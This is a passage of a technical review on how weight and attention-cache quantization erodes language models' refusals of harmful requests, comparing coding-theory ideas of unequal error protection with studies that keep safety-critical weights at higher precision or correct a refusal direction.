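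Errors that cancel could produce the same pattern. Suppose a refusal has a margin of 2. Rounding in the fourth layer adds 1 to it, rounding in the fifth subtracts 2, and rounding in all the later layers subtracts a total of 0.5. With only the first three layers protected, the margin is 2 + 1 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the model refuses. Protecting the fourth layer as well removes the +1, so the margin falls to −0.5 and the model complies. Protecting the fifth layer too removes the −2, so the margin rises to 1.5 and the model refuses again.

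Kaya's mirror-image method could help distinguish between the two explanations. With three layers protected, reversing the sign of the fourth layer's error should cause many more flips if errors cancel, but should have much less effect if the boundary is the cause. Either way, an engineer cannot assume that protecting more of the model will make it safer, and has to test each combination.

### Do the channel experiments identify safety channels?

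The score is based on the assumption that refusal depends on particular channels. To support this, Xu and colleagues rounded subsets of channels in Qwen's first layer. Rounding all the channels except outliers flipped 50.0% of refusals, while rounding a random 5% flipped 6.2%. They conclude that it matters which channels are rounded, not just how many. But the first subset contained 95% of the channels and the second only 5%, so the comparison can't show whether the difference came from which channels were rounded or from how many.

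Their AdvBench experiments include fairer comparisons:

| Channels rounded | Share of channels | Lost in Qwen-2.5-7B | Lost in Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 5% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Random | 5% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Smallest activations | 50% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Random | 50% | 49.3% | 10.4% |

Rounding channels with large activations harms refusal more than rounding the same number of random channels, especially in Qwen. However, the researchers chose these channels by magnitude, not by their role in refusal, and measured only refusals, so the channels may be just as important for arithmetic or grammar.

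The paper's explanation of low scores also contradicts its own mathematics. The channel-geometry bound implies that when a score is near zero, a shared scale already gives the safety channels nearly the best resolution available, as the method section also states. Yet the discussion describes low-score models as those in which shared scales crush the safety features, a description that fits high-score models. The bound therefore cannot explain why Qwen, the paper's main example of refusal overlapping with outliers, collapsed so completely. In any case, Qwen's score of 54.5% is not low by the paper's own thresholds.

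Xu and colleagues looked for a more direct link by measuring how much of the rounding error lay along the refusal direction. This part of the error was 8.2 times as large in Qwen's critical layer as in Mistral's, but Qwen's total error was 4.5 times as large, so the share along the refusal direction was only 1.8 times as large. It is also unclear what the comparison means, because the refusal direction comes from the residual stream and the error from the keys and values, which are different spaces.

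### Is the protection specific to safety?

Xu and colleagues report no test of perplexity, instruction-following or any other general ability under either remedy, so their results cannot establish whether protecting two layers restores Qwen's refusals in particular or repairs the model as a whole. If refusals recovered while other abilities stayed broken, those layers would hold something that refusal specifically needs.

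Other studies suggest that an ordinary repair, not specific to safety, could work. *KVTuner* (2025) measured how much cache rounding disturbs each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, without considering safety. With 8-bit keys, only the first and last layers had notably high errors, and the pattern of errors was similar for mathematics problems and general conversations. These are also the two layers that flipped more than 10% of refusals in the AdvBench scan. They probably stand out because their keys are hard to round, whatever the prompt is about.

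Qwen's keys have extreme outliers. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* reports that the largest key values in some layers are more than 250 times the median, compared with a peak of about ten times in Mistral. Its quantizer, which handles outliers separately, restored Qwen's average accuracy to 72.8% at about 5 bits per value, compared with 71.7% at full precision, without using any information about refusal. Xu and colleagues found that rounding only Qwen's keys to 4 bits lost 92.2% of refusals, while rounding only its values lost 0.6%. Xia and colleagues similarly keep a small share of sensitive key channels at higher precision, but to preserve general accuracy.

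For Mistral, finer scales seem to reduce churn in general. With KIVI at 4 bits, the model lost 31 refusals and gained 30, so its overall refusal rate barely changed. With the plain quantizer, it lost 50 and gained 44.

*AnchorKV* (2026) describes a safety-specific remedy for eviction, which shrinks the cache by deleting the entries of some tokens instead of rounding them all. The researchers computed a refusal direction from the keys at one layer, and it separated new harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. They used this direction to adjust which tokens the cache keeps, with a setting that controls how strongly safety counts. Stronger settings did not steadily make the model safer, much as protecting more layers did not steadily help Qwen.

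Widening the margin may work better than protecting the cache in models like Mistral. When Xu and colleagues added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, Mistral's lost refusals at 4 bits fell from 15.2% to 0.6%, compared with 7.3% under grouping. The reported percentages imply that, with the instruction, the model refused 512 of the 520 requests at full precision, up from 328, and lost three of those refusals to rounding. The instruction also cut DeepSeek's losses at 3 bits from 51.6% to 11.1%. It did little for Qwen at 4 bits, where losses fell only to 79.9%, and at 2 bits it increased losses in four of the nine models. The test used only harmful requests, so it did not measure how many harmless ones the instruction led the models to refuse.

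## Coding theory on protecting important information first

Xu and colleagues found which cache layers to protect largely by trying them. Communication engineers have a theory for a similar problem, in which a noisy link carries information of unequal importance and lacks the capacity to protect all of it well.

### Packet headers and repetition

The internet carries data in packets, each with a header, which includes the destination address, and a payload, which holds the content. An error in the header can cause the whole packet to be lost, while one in the payload might spoil only a single pixel of a picture. Unequal error protection makes header errors rarer than payload errors.

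The simplest way to do this is repetition. Suppose a packet has 10 header bits and 90 payload bits, and the link flips 1% of bits at random. With no protection, 9.6% of packets arrive with at least one wrong header bit. If the sender transmits each header bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, a header bit is wrong only when at least two of its copies flip:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

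Now only 0.3% of packets have a damaged header, and the packet has grown from 100 bits to 120. Repeating the payload as well would take 300 bits.

### Special bits and special messages

*Unequal Error Protection* (Borade, Nakiboğlu and Zheng, 2008) distinguishes between protecting bits and protecting messages. In bit-wise protection, certain bits matter more than others whatever the rest of the message contains, as with a packet header. In message-wise protection, one message out of many matters more, such as an emergency alarm. The receiver must recognize the alarm, although no particular bit of it is special.

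A special message is subject to two kinds of error: missed detection, when the sender transmits it and the receiver decodes something else, and false alarm, when the sender transmits an ordinary message and the receiver decodes it as the special one. Missed detection is the greater concern when the special message is an emergency signal, but a command that reboots a satellite needs more protection against false alarms.

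To compare codes, engineers look at how quickly the chance of an error falls as the code gets longer. If a code uses n symbols and its error chance is roughly

P ≈ e^(−nE)

then E is its error exponent. A larger exponent means that errors become rare faster. An exponent of zero means that the error chance falls more slowly than exponentially, if it falls at all.

Every noisy channel also has a capacity, the highest rate at which a sender can transmit while making errors as rare as desired. At capacity, the error exponent for the whole message is zero. Borade and colleagues asked whether a small part of the information could still have a positive exponent.

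A sender who wants a positive error exponent for even one special bit must transmit below capacity, unless the receiver can send feedback. The bit divides all possible messages into two halves, so the receiver has to divide all possible received sequences into two halves as well. At capacity, the messages are packed too tightly to leave a wide gap between the halves.

A single special message can have a positive exponent at capacity. Take a binary symmetric channel that flips each bit with probability 0.1, which has a capacity of about 0.53 bits per symbol. Near capacity, ordinary messages arrive with about half ones and half zeros. The sender represents the special message as a long run of zeros, which arrives with about 10% ones. The receiver decodes any sequence without the usual half-and-half mix as the special message, so a missed detection requires the noise to flip about half of the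 zeros. The formula in the paper gives an exponent of

½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511

Since e^(−0.511) is 0.6, each extra symbol multiplies the chance of a missed detection by about 0.6, and ten extra symbols multiply it by about 0.006. A sender who used the entire code to repeat a single bit would get the same exponent, but this code also carries ordinary messages at full capacity.

A special bit can be well protected even though its error exponent at capacity is zero. In a block of 10,000 symbols, the sender could use 100 to repeat the special bit. This takes up 1% of the block and makes the chance of an error in that bit less than one in 10²². The exponent is zero because, to stay at capacity, the share of the block used for repetition must shrink towards zero as blocks get longer.

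With feedback and variable-length blocks, a special bit can also reach 0.511. *Bit-wise Unequal Error Protection for Variable Length Block Codes with Feedback* (Nakiboğlu, Gorantla and colleagues, 2011) extended the feedback results to all rates below capacity. But a language model's layers pass information in only one direction, so the results without feedback are the closer comparison.

Borade and colleagues give only lower and upper bounds on the best exponent for false alarms, about 0.73 and 0.88 on the same channel. The receiver can reach the lower figure by accepting a sequence as the special message only if it has close to 10% ones, but this rule gives up the exponential protection against missed detections. Without feedback, the receiver is in effect choosing a threshold for the share of ones, and moving it makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common.

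### Refusal as a bit and as a message

A model's activations encode whether to refuse, along with the topic, the language and everything else the reply needs. The refusal decision is one special bit in bit-wise terms, and errors in either direction count equally. In message-wise terms, refusing is one special reply among a vast number of possible replies, so answering a harmful request is a missed detection and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm.

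The message-wise version is more useful for judging a compressed model. On jailbreak-style prompts, for example, Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B had fewer missed detections but more false alarms than the original.

The design with the 0.511 exponent also suggests a blunt way to preserve refusals, which is to refuse whenever the signal looks unusual. This does little harm on the noisy channel because ordinary messages reliably arrive with about half ones. Harmless requests vary much more, and some closely resemble harmful ones, so a chat model that followed the same rule would probably refuse many harmless requests. The exponents do not apply to language models, because they describe very long codes at capacity, and a model's activations have no known capacity in this sense.

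### Dividing a fixed number of bits

Bit allocation is closer to what a quantizer does. Huang and Schultheiss (1963), in *Block Quantization of Correlated Gaussian Random Variables*, studied how to store a block of correlated values with a fixed total number of bits. They transformed the values into independent ones, quantized each separately and transformed the result back. Sakrison extended the underlying theory in 1968 to cases where some errors matter more than others, according to *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026), which applies the theory to language models.

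Suppose coordinate i has variance σᵢ² and importance wᵢ, and receives bᵢ bits. Each extra bit cuts the squared error to about a quarter, so the total weighted error is proportional to

Σ wᵢ σᵢ² 2^(−2bᵢ)

The bits must average b̄. If one coordinate contributes more to this sum than another, moving a small fraction of a bit to it from the other reduces the total. At the best allocation, therefore, every coordinate contributes the same amount. Taking logarithms gives

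bᵢ = b̄ + ½ log₂(wᵢσᵢ² / G)

where G is the geometric mean of wᵢσᵢ² over all coordinates. Each coordinate gets an even share of the bits plus a correction, and becoming four times as important earns it one more bit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BAQ*, derive the same rule for the weights of language models from the step²/12 formula.

Suppose 1,024 coordinates have equal variance, and one has importance 256 while the rest have importance 1. The geometric mean of the importances is 256^(1/1024), or 2^(1/128). The important coordinate gains ½ × (8 − 1/128) = 3.996 bits, and each of the others loses ½ × 1/128 = 0.004 bits. The table shows the results when more coordinates have importance 256.

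| Coordinates protected | Bits gained by each | Bits lost by each of the others | Squared error in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.996 | 0.004 | +0.5% |
| 10 | 3.96 | 0.04 | +5.6% |
| 100 | 3.61 | 0.39 | +72% |
| 512 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 16 times as large |

A quantizer usually cannot remove 0.004 bits from a number, but it can take one bit from each of four coordinates and give all four to the important one. This raises the total squared error in the other 1,023 coordinates by 1.2%.

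If refusal occupies few dimensions, protecting it could therefore add little overhead, but not if refusal shares most of its components with other abilities. Li and Kim found that about 70% of the units in a Llama-2 chat model served both safety and general ability. Protecting that many would add even more overhead than the case in the last row of the table.

The calculation also assumes that the important direction is one of the stored coordinates, but a refusal direction is usually a mixture of many channels. If it were spread equally across all 1,024, every channel would be equally important to refusal, so the formula would assign them all the same number of bits. Mixed precision across channels would then give refusal no extra protection, even though refusal occupied a single dimension. A transformation like the one Huang and Schultheiss used could address this: rotate the coordinates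 so that the refusal direction becomes one of them, quantize, and rotate back. An engineer would have to do this for every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, which would require extra computation.

### Important for what?

Most work that applies this rule to language models defines importance by the effect on predicting text or reproducing a layer's output. *RateQuant* (Zuo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides bits among the parts of an attention cache according to how strongly each part affects next-word prediction on 16 passages of Wikipedia text. At an average of 4 bits, this allocation removed about 76% of the rise in perplexity that equal bits caused, averaged over five models.

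Their results also show how the rule can go wrong. The formula assumes that each extra bit divides the squared error by 4, but for the quantizers they measured, the factor ranged from 3.6 to 5.3. With KIVI at 2.5 bits, dividing the bits equally gave a perplexity of 49.3. Allocating them using another quantizer's error curve raised it to 87.0, while using KIVI's own curve lowered it to 14.9.

An extra bit per weight takes more storage in a large matrix than in a small one, so *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) gives more bits to the parts of a model with higher sensitivity per weight. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) finds that the best allocation usually stays within one bit of the average.

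None of these measures of importance includes refusal, so the allocation could take bits away from whatever refusal depends on. To protect refusal, an engineer would have to add a measure of how errors affect it. Trials on safety-critical weights attempt this.

### Protecting a network's memory

Engineers already use unequal protection in neural networks to guard against faulty memory, which flips stored bits. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (Huang, Siegel and Jiang, 2020) protected only some of the bits in each weight of two image classifiers, using a learning algorithm to choose which bit positions to protect in each layer. With 1% of bits flipping, protecting the same leading bits in every layer of ResNet-18 needed at least 4.5% extra storage to avoid a sharp drop in accuracy. The algorithm's selection needed 3.9%, a reduction of 14.3%. With an ideal error-correcting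 code, the reduction would be 25.7%.

The algorithm sometimes protected lower bits instead of the most significant ones. A weight in the standard 32-bit format has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that gives its digits. Changing a high exponent bit from 0 to 1 can make the weight billions of times larger, while changing it from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight almost to zero, which usually does little harm. Some high exponent bits were nearly always 1, so the algorithm left them unprotected.

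In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) flipped one bit position at a time in the values that a network computes as it runs. They tested 16 models, including five that generate text. In Llama-3-8B, with 1% of values affected, flipping one exponent bit raised perplexity from 6.64 to 7.01, and flipping the next higher bit raised it to 98.6.

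They then designed memory with three levels of protection. The sign and exponent have a code that corrects single errors and detects double ones, the upper fraction bits have one that corrects single errors, and the lowest fraction bits have no protection. Across all the models, the lowest 6 bits could safely go unprotected in FP16, 4 in bf16, and 15 in the 32-bit format. The error-correcting circuit was 27.8% smaller than one that protects every bit equally.

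For the text generators, "safe" meant that perplexity rose by no more than 1%. That limit is a weak guarantee that refusal is preserved, since one of Kaya's builds changed how often it complied with jailbreak prompts even though its perplexity rose by less than 1%.

The size of an error also predicted its harm poorly. In an image generator, bit flips reduced picture quality by 28 to 40 decibels more than normally distributed noise of the same variance, meaning the squared error in the picture was at least 600 times as large.

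*Kelle* (2025) describes a similar method for the attention cache, which it keeps in memory that loses its contents unless regularly refreshed. The method refreshes important tokens and significant bits more often. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) finds that memory faults in the cache generally do less harm than faults in the weights, and that the harm varies between layers but doesn't simply rise or fall with depth.

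### Training a compressor to keep chosen information

Unequal protection can apply to features as well as bits. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) starts from the fact that two compressed versions of the same activations can have equal squared error but preserve different information. For example, one might preserve the information a simple classifier uses to detect French, while the other preserves the information it uses to detect danger.

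Deshpande calls a linear classifier fitted to the activations, with a penalty λ on large coefficients, a readout. The training method fits readouts to both the original and the reconstructed activations. It penalizes differences between their predictions as well as ordinary reconstruction error. A prior sets the weight given to each readout.

To see what the prior does, Deshpande analyzes a simpler compressor that can keep only a fixed number of directions. If direction i has strength σᵢ across n examples, the cost of dropping it is

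ωᵢ × (σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + nλ))²

where ωᵢ is the weight that the prior gives it. This version of the formula requires the prior to line up with the directions in the data. If all the ωᵢ are equal, the cost always rises with σᵢ, so the compressor keeps the strongest directions, exactly as it would if it minimized squared error. Only a structured prior, which favours some readouts over others, can change which directions survive. Suppose nλ is 1 and two directions have σ² of 9 and 1. Their costs are 0.81 and 0.25 before weighting, so the compressor keeps the weaker direction only if the prior gives it more than 3.24 times the weight.

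In an experiment with artificial data, a structured prior reduced errors in the protected readouts by 25.3% without visibly worsening reconstruction. Deshpande also trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 with an unstructured prior, and errors in the readouts fell by 10.6% to 11.4% on average, so real autoencoders have some freedom that the simpler analysis leaves out. Deshpande did not test a structured prior on a language model, so it remains unknown whether such a prior could preserve a readout for harmful requests.

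### Where the analogy fails

The designers of a packet format choose which bits form the header, but an engineer compressing a language model has to estimate where it stores refusal, because nobody chose the location. Misjudging how important a direction is has little effect on the allocation, since doubling wᵢ adds only half a bit. Choosing the wrong direction is a more serious error. If the weight of 256 goes to a direction that refusal does not use, refusal becomes one of the 1,023 coordinates that lose bits. The engineer could hedge by protecting several candidates, since protecting all eleven of the category directions that Joad and colleagues found would take only about 0.04 bits from each of the other coordinates.

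Rounding error also differs from channel noise. A noisy channel makes new errors with every transmission, so three copies of a bit rarely all fail together. A quantizer rounds each weight once, and the same error then affects every prompt. If three copies of a weight of −0.06 are all rounded to 0.00, a majority vote among them still gives 0.00.

Extra bits still help whether or not the error is random, because they reduce the largest error that rounding can make. Four more bits make the rounding step about sixteen times smaller. But the formula adds up expected squared errors, so it ignores the possibility that fixed errors cancel, as they may in Qwen's partly protected attention cache. The engineer can also measure a fixed error before releasing the build and try to correct it, which a sender cannot do with future noise.

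The biggest difference is in the decoder. In *Autoencoder-Based Unequal Error Protection Codes*, Ninkovic, Vukobratovic and colleagues (2021) trained a sender and a receiver together to exchange 16 messages over a noisy channel. They split the messages into two classes and used a weight in the training objective to set how much errors in each class counted. Raising one class's weight made its errors rarer and the other's more common. This worked because the receiver learned the code along with the sender.

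A language model's later layers are trained on uncompressed activations and normally have no chance to adapt to quantized ones. In Deshpande's experiments, new readouts fitted to the reconstructed activations worked better under the new training method, but GPT-2's own later layers did not benefit on every task. With these reconstructions, they were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at working out which name completes a sentence than with those from an ordinary autoencoder. A new classifier might therefore detect harmful requests in a model's compressed activations while the model itself still answers them.

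## Storing safety-critical weights at higher precision

To prioritize refusal, an engineer can keep the weights it seems to depend on at 16 bits and round the rest to lower precision. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) proposes this for weights that lead a model to answer "unknown" when a question lacks information, but does not test it. Two other studies test mixed precision for safety. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) protects the chosen weights without retraining. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries something similar, but its main method retrains the compressed model on the original model's answers.

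### Choosing which weights to keep

Al Hakim and colleagues begin by measuring how sensitive a model's loss L is to each weight θ:

I(θ) = average of (∂L/∂θ)²

They compute this once on 128 harmful requests from AdvBench and once on 128 ordinary instructions from a public dataset called Dolly, then subtract:

safety score = I_safe(θ) − β × I_general(θ)

They set β to 1. They compute a fairness score the same way, using sentences that each come with a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped ending, and Wikipedia text for general ability. They then add the two scores, keep the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and use AWQ to round the rest to 4 bits.

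The squared derivative suits rounding better than Wei and colleagues' importance score, which estimates the effect of deleting a weight. However, the squared derivative doesn't account for the step size.

The subtraction can also prioritize a weight that matters less to safety. Suppose weight A scores 10 for safety and 12 for general ability, while weight B scores 1 and 0. With β at 1, the totals are −2 and 1, so B gets priority, although the same error in A would do ten times as much damage to safety. With β at 0.5, the totals are 4 and 1, and the order reverses. But values of β from 0.5 to 1.5 gave similar results on Llama-3.1-8B.

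Chen and colleagues use the same deletion score as Wei and colleagues, averaged over calibration text, and do not subtract each weight's importance for general ability. The weights they call safety-critical may therefore just be the ones that matter most for that text.

### Memory cost

Keeping 60% of weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits takes 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, ignoring the storage for scales, the sizes are:

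| Share of weights at 16 bits | Bits per weight | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 GB |
| 20% | 6.4 | 6.4 GB |
| 40% | 8.8 | 8.8 GB |
| 60% | 11.2 | 11.2 GB |
| All | 16 | 16 GB |

The software also needs a record of which weights are stored at which precision. A one-bit marker for each weight would bring the 60% build to an average of 12.2 bits per weight. Al Hakim and colleagues do not report memory use or speed.

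An ordinary 8-bit build would take 8 GB, and most audits find that 8-bit builds still refuse harmful requests. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, two 8-bit formats raised the success rate of English attacks by at most 2.3 percentage points. Methods that protect general ability usually keep far fewer weights at high precision. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) describes LLM-MQ, which keeps 0.5% of outlier weights at 16 bits and chooses 2, 3 or 4 bits for each layer within a fixed memory budget.

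### Safety in English, Korean and Arabic

Al Hakim and colleagues tested three models on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in each language. Another language model labelled each reply safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or unrelated to the request). The table gives the share of safe replies, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
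| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

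The Llama results are too good to be explained by restoring safety lost in compression. The protected build keeps some of the original weights and rounds the rest, so it should behave much like the original, yet it gave safe replies to four times as many Korean requests. The original did badly mainly because 58% of its Korean replies and 46% of its Arabic replies were invalid. In the protected build, at most 34% of Korean replies and 11% of Arabic replies can have been invalid. Rounding 40% of a model's weights is unlikely to make it so much more coherent in two languages. A difference in prompts or settings between the runs seems a more likely explanation.

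Invalid replies also make it harder to interpret the damage that Al Hakim and colleagues attribute to AWQ. In Arabic, Llama's safe replies fell from 31.9% to 24.7%, but its unsafe replies fell too, from 21.4% to 11.1%. The model had become worse at Arabic, but there is little sign that it had become more willing to help with harmful requests.

On two other English tests, AWQ had done little damage for protection to repair, raising the attack success rate by at most 2.6 points and lowering it in three of six cases. The clearest repair was in Gemma on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that models should refuse. AWQ had raised Gemma's rate from 5.4% to 8.0%, and protection lowered it to 6.6%. On the 300 requests in HEx-PHI, protection cut Qwen's rate from 14.0% to 10.0%, a drop of 12 requests that took it below the original model's 12.7%.

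Protecting fewer weights hardly changed the results. With 60%, 40% and 20% of Llama's weights at 16 bits, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 7.3%, 7.0% and 6.7%, compared with 9.0% for plain AWQ. Perhaps the top 20% contains nearly all the weights that matter for safety, in which case a 6.4-bit build would give similar protection with much less memory. But the difference between 9.0% and 6.7% is only seven requests. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, the build with 20% protected scored 73.8%, below the unprotected build's 75.9%, which is hard to explain if protection works as intended.

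General ability did not suffer. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older model, the protected builds won 61%, 74% and 75% of comparisons, compared with 60%, 67% and 71% for the originals. Al Hakim and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and a build that had only become more likely to refuse requests in general would also have scored better on their safety tests.

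### Fairness in five languages

CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, with 50% as the ideal. In English and French, protection brought four of six results closer to 50% than plain AWQ did, but no result moved by more than about 1.6 points.

MBBQ, which covers English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, gives a bias score of zero when stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers balance. The original, AWQ and protected models all scored within 0.03 of zero. In 24 comparisons across models, languages and question types, the protected model scored closer to zero than the plain AWQ model in 10 and further away in 13, with one tie. Compression introduced almost no bias for protection to repair, so these results provide little evidence about whether protection works.

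Protection recovered the most on Jigsaw, where models classify comments as toxic or harmless. AWQ lowered Gemma's fairness score from 0.487 to 0.412, and protection raised it to 0.477. But guessing would score 0.5, so the original model was no better than chance.

### How much of the damage comes from rounding?

Chen and colleagues first assessed four quantizers on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B. AWQ involves no training, but AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, as used in this study, also fine-tune the model, so their results depend on the training data. For that data, the researchers tried ordinary conversations, ten examples that teach unconditional obedience, and ten harmful requests with harmful answers.

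The Llama model originally answered 0.3% of harmful requests. The table shows the figures afterwards. Every row except the top one is at 4 bits.

| Method | Ordinary conversations | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at 16 bits | not reported | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

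Most of the damage from the obedience and harmful examples therefore came from fine-tuning. The same may be true of ordinary conversations, because 8-bit models (15.1% with LLM-QAT and 41.7% with QLoRA) did almost as badly as 4-bit ones. An 8-bit step is 17 times smaller than a 4-bit one, so if rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit figures should have been much lower.

Chen and colleagues also report that the model compressed with AWQ answered 42.4% of the requests. That figure comes from sampling settings that weaken refusal. The uncompressed model answered 25.1% under the same settings, so the increase with AWQ was about 17 points.

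### Patching with the original model's answers

Q-resafe works in four steps:

1. The original and compressed models answer the same prompts. Chen and colleagues label the original's reply, a, as preferred and the compressed model's reply, b, as rejected.
2. They score the compressed model's weights and select the top 60%, repeating the selection every 1,000 training steps.
3. They train those weights to favour a over b, using direct preference optimization (DPO).
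4. They round the updates to the same low precision as the rest of the model.

DPO compares the probability p that the patched model gives each reply with the probability p₀ before patching:

d = log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))

Training increases d, so the original model's reply becomes relatively more likely. Under the rule, that reply is the preferred one whatever the prompt is about, so training on ordinary conversations makes the compressed model imitate the original in general, not specifically refuse.

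The patched models answered far fewer harmful requests at every bit-width. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, using ordinary conversations for the methods that involve training:

| Bits per weight | Q-resafe | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6% | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
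| 2 | 12.4% | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

Selecting weights does not explain this success. When Chen and colleagues updated every weight, the 4-bit model answered 1.6% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the 1.8% it answered with 60% updated. With only 20% updated, it answered 13.9%. Plain DPO on all the weights also matched Q-resafe, as both cut QLoRA's figure to 2.4%. Selection does save computing time. Updating 60% of the weights took 1.2 GPU hours, compared with 2.1 for all of them.

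Patching adds little memory. Chen and colleagues list 3.5 GB for the patched 4-bit Llama, 2.8 to 3.5 GB for the other 4-bit versions and 12.6 GB for the original. These figures are rough, because they list the same 4-bit sizes for Gemma even though the original Gemma is a third larger. After training on ordinary conversations, the patched Llama scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.65 for the original. On AlpacaEval it scored 69.7, compared with 71.4 for the original. Like Al Hakim and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

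They also ran a version without training, which is closer to Critical Weight Protection: they kept the selected weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest with AWQ. Averaged over six sampling settings that weaken refusal, the results at 4 bits were:

| Model | Original | AWQ | AWQ with selected weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.6% | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 9.7% | 15.9% | 10.3% |

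This is the best evidence that higher precision can restore refusal, because the protected builds end up close to their originals rather than far beyond them. Chen and colleagues don't give the size of these builds, but at their usual 60%, the Llama build would take about 8.8 GB, more than the 6.0 to 6.5 GB they list for 8-bit models.

### Would any 60% of the weights do?

Neither study kept an equal number of randomly chosen weights at 16 bits for comparison. A random choice should also help a great deal, so we can't attribute the benefit to choosing weights for safety.

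Restoring a random 60% of weights removes about 60% of the squared rounding error. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the noise in a refusal's margin shrinks to 63% of its former size (√0.4). A refusal with a margin of one original standard deviation would then flip 5.7% of the time instead of 15.9%, and one with a margin of two would flip 0.08% of the time instead of 2.3%. Any consistent shift towards compliance caused by rounding would shrink to 40% of its size on average.

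A second control would keep the same number of weights intact but choose those that matter for general ability. Al Hakim and colleagues came close to this once, for fairness only and in one model. They reversed the fairness score to favour weights important for general ability but not for fairness. Gemma then chose the stereotyped answer on StereoSet 51.6% of the time, compared with 50.2% under the normal score and 50.5% under plain AWQ. The difference between the reversed and normal scores is about 29 of 2,122 questions. The reversed score also did worse than plain AWQ, which is strange because it kept 60% of weights intact and plain AWQ kept none.

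They also compared their safety score with Q-resafe's, using each to protect the same share of Llama's weights. With 20% protected, their score gave a lower attack success rate on HEx-PHI (6.7% against 9.3%), but Q-resafe's gave a lower rate on Do-Not-Answer (3.4% against 4.8%). Both scores were meant to find weights important for safety, so this does not replace a comparison with randomly chosen weights.

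In Chen and colleagues' version without training, keeping the selected weights at 16 bits reversed about 97% of the rise in harmful answers in Llama, but at most 40% of the loss on AlpacaEval. In Gemma, it reversed about 90% of both. The selected weights may therefore have mattered more to refusal than to general performance in Llama, while in Gemma the method seems to repair compression damage in general.

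A proper trial would fix the memory budget and compare a uniform format with formats that keep some weights at higher precision, where those weights are chosen for safety, for general ability or at random. *FAMPWQ* (2026) makes part of this comparison, measuring perplexity for mixed precision and for uniform 4-bit weights at a similar average number of bits.

### Correcting one direction instead

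If refusal depends on one feature direction, there is a much cheaper way to protect it. Take a weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, with rounding error E = Ŵ − W. For an input x, the error in the output is Ex. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the error in the reading along r is rᵀEx. Subtracting that error from the output gives

corrected output = Ŵx − r(rᵀE)x

The reading along r is now exactly what W would have produced for any x, because rᵀr = 1. The correction r(rᵀE) is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row.

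For example, take r = (0.6, 0.8) and this error:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0.10 |

The row rᵀE is (0.06, 0.05). Subtracting r(rᵀE) leaves:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.064 | −0.080 |
| Output 2 | −0.048 | 0.060 |

Multiplying either column by r now gives zero, so no input can disturb the reading. The correction protects the direction but not the individual weights. The total squared error falls only from 0.0225 to 0.0164, and a weight that rounding had left exact is now off by 0.048.

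A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 8.4 MB at 4 bits. The correction requires storing two vectors, r and rᵀE, of 4,096 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, they add about 16 kB, or 0.2% of the matrix's size. Keeping 60% of the same matrix at 16 bits would add about 15 MB, roughly 900 times as much. Correcting eleven directions, one for each refusal category that Joad and colleagues studied, would add only about 2% of the matrix's size.

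### The closest trial

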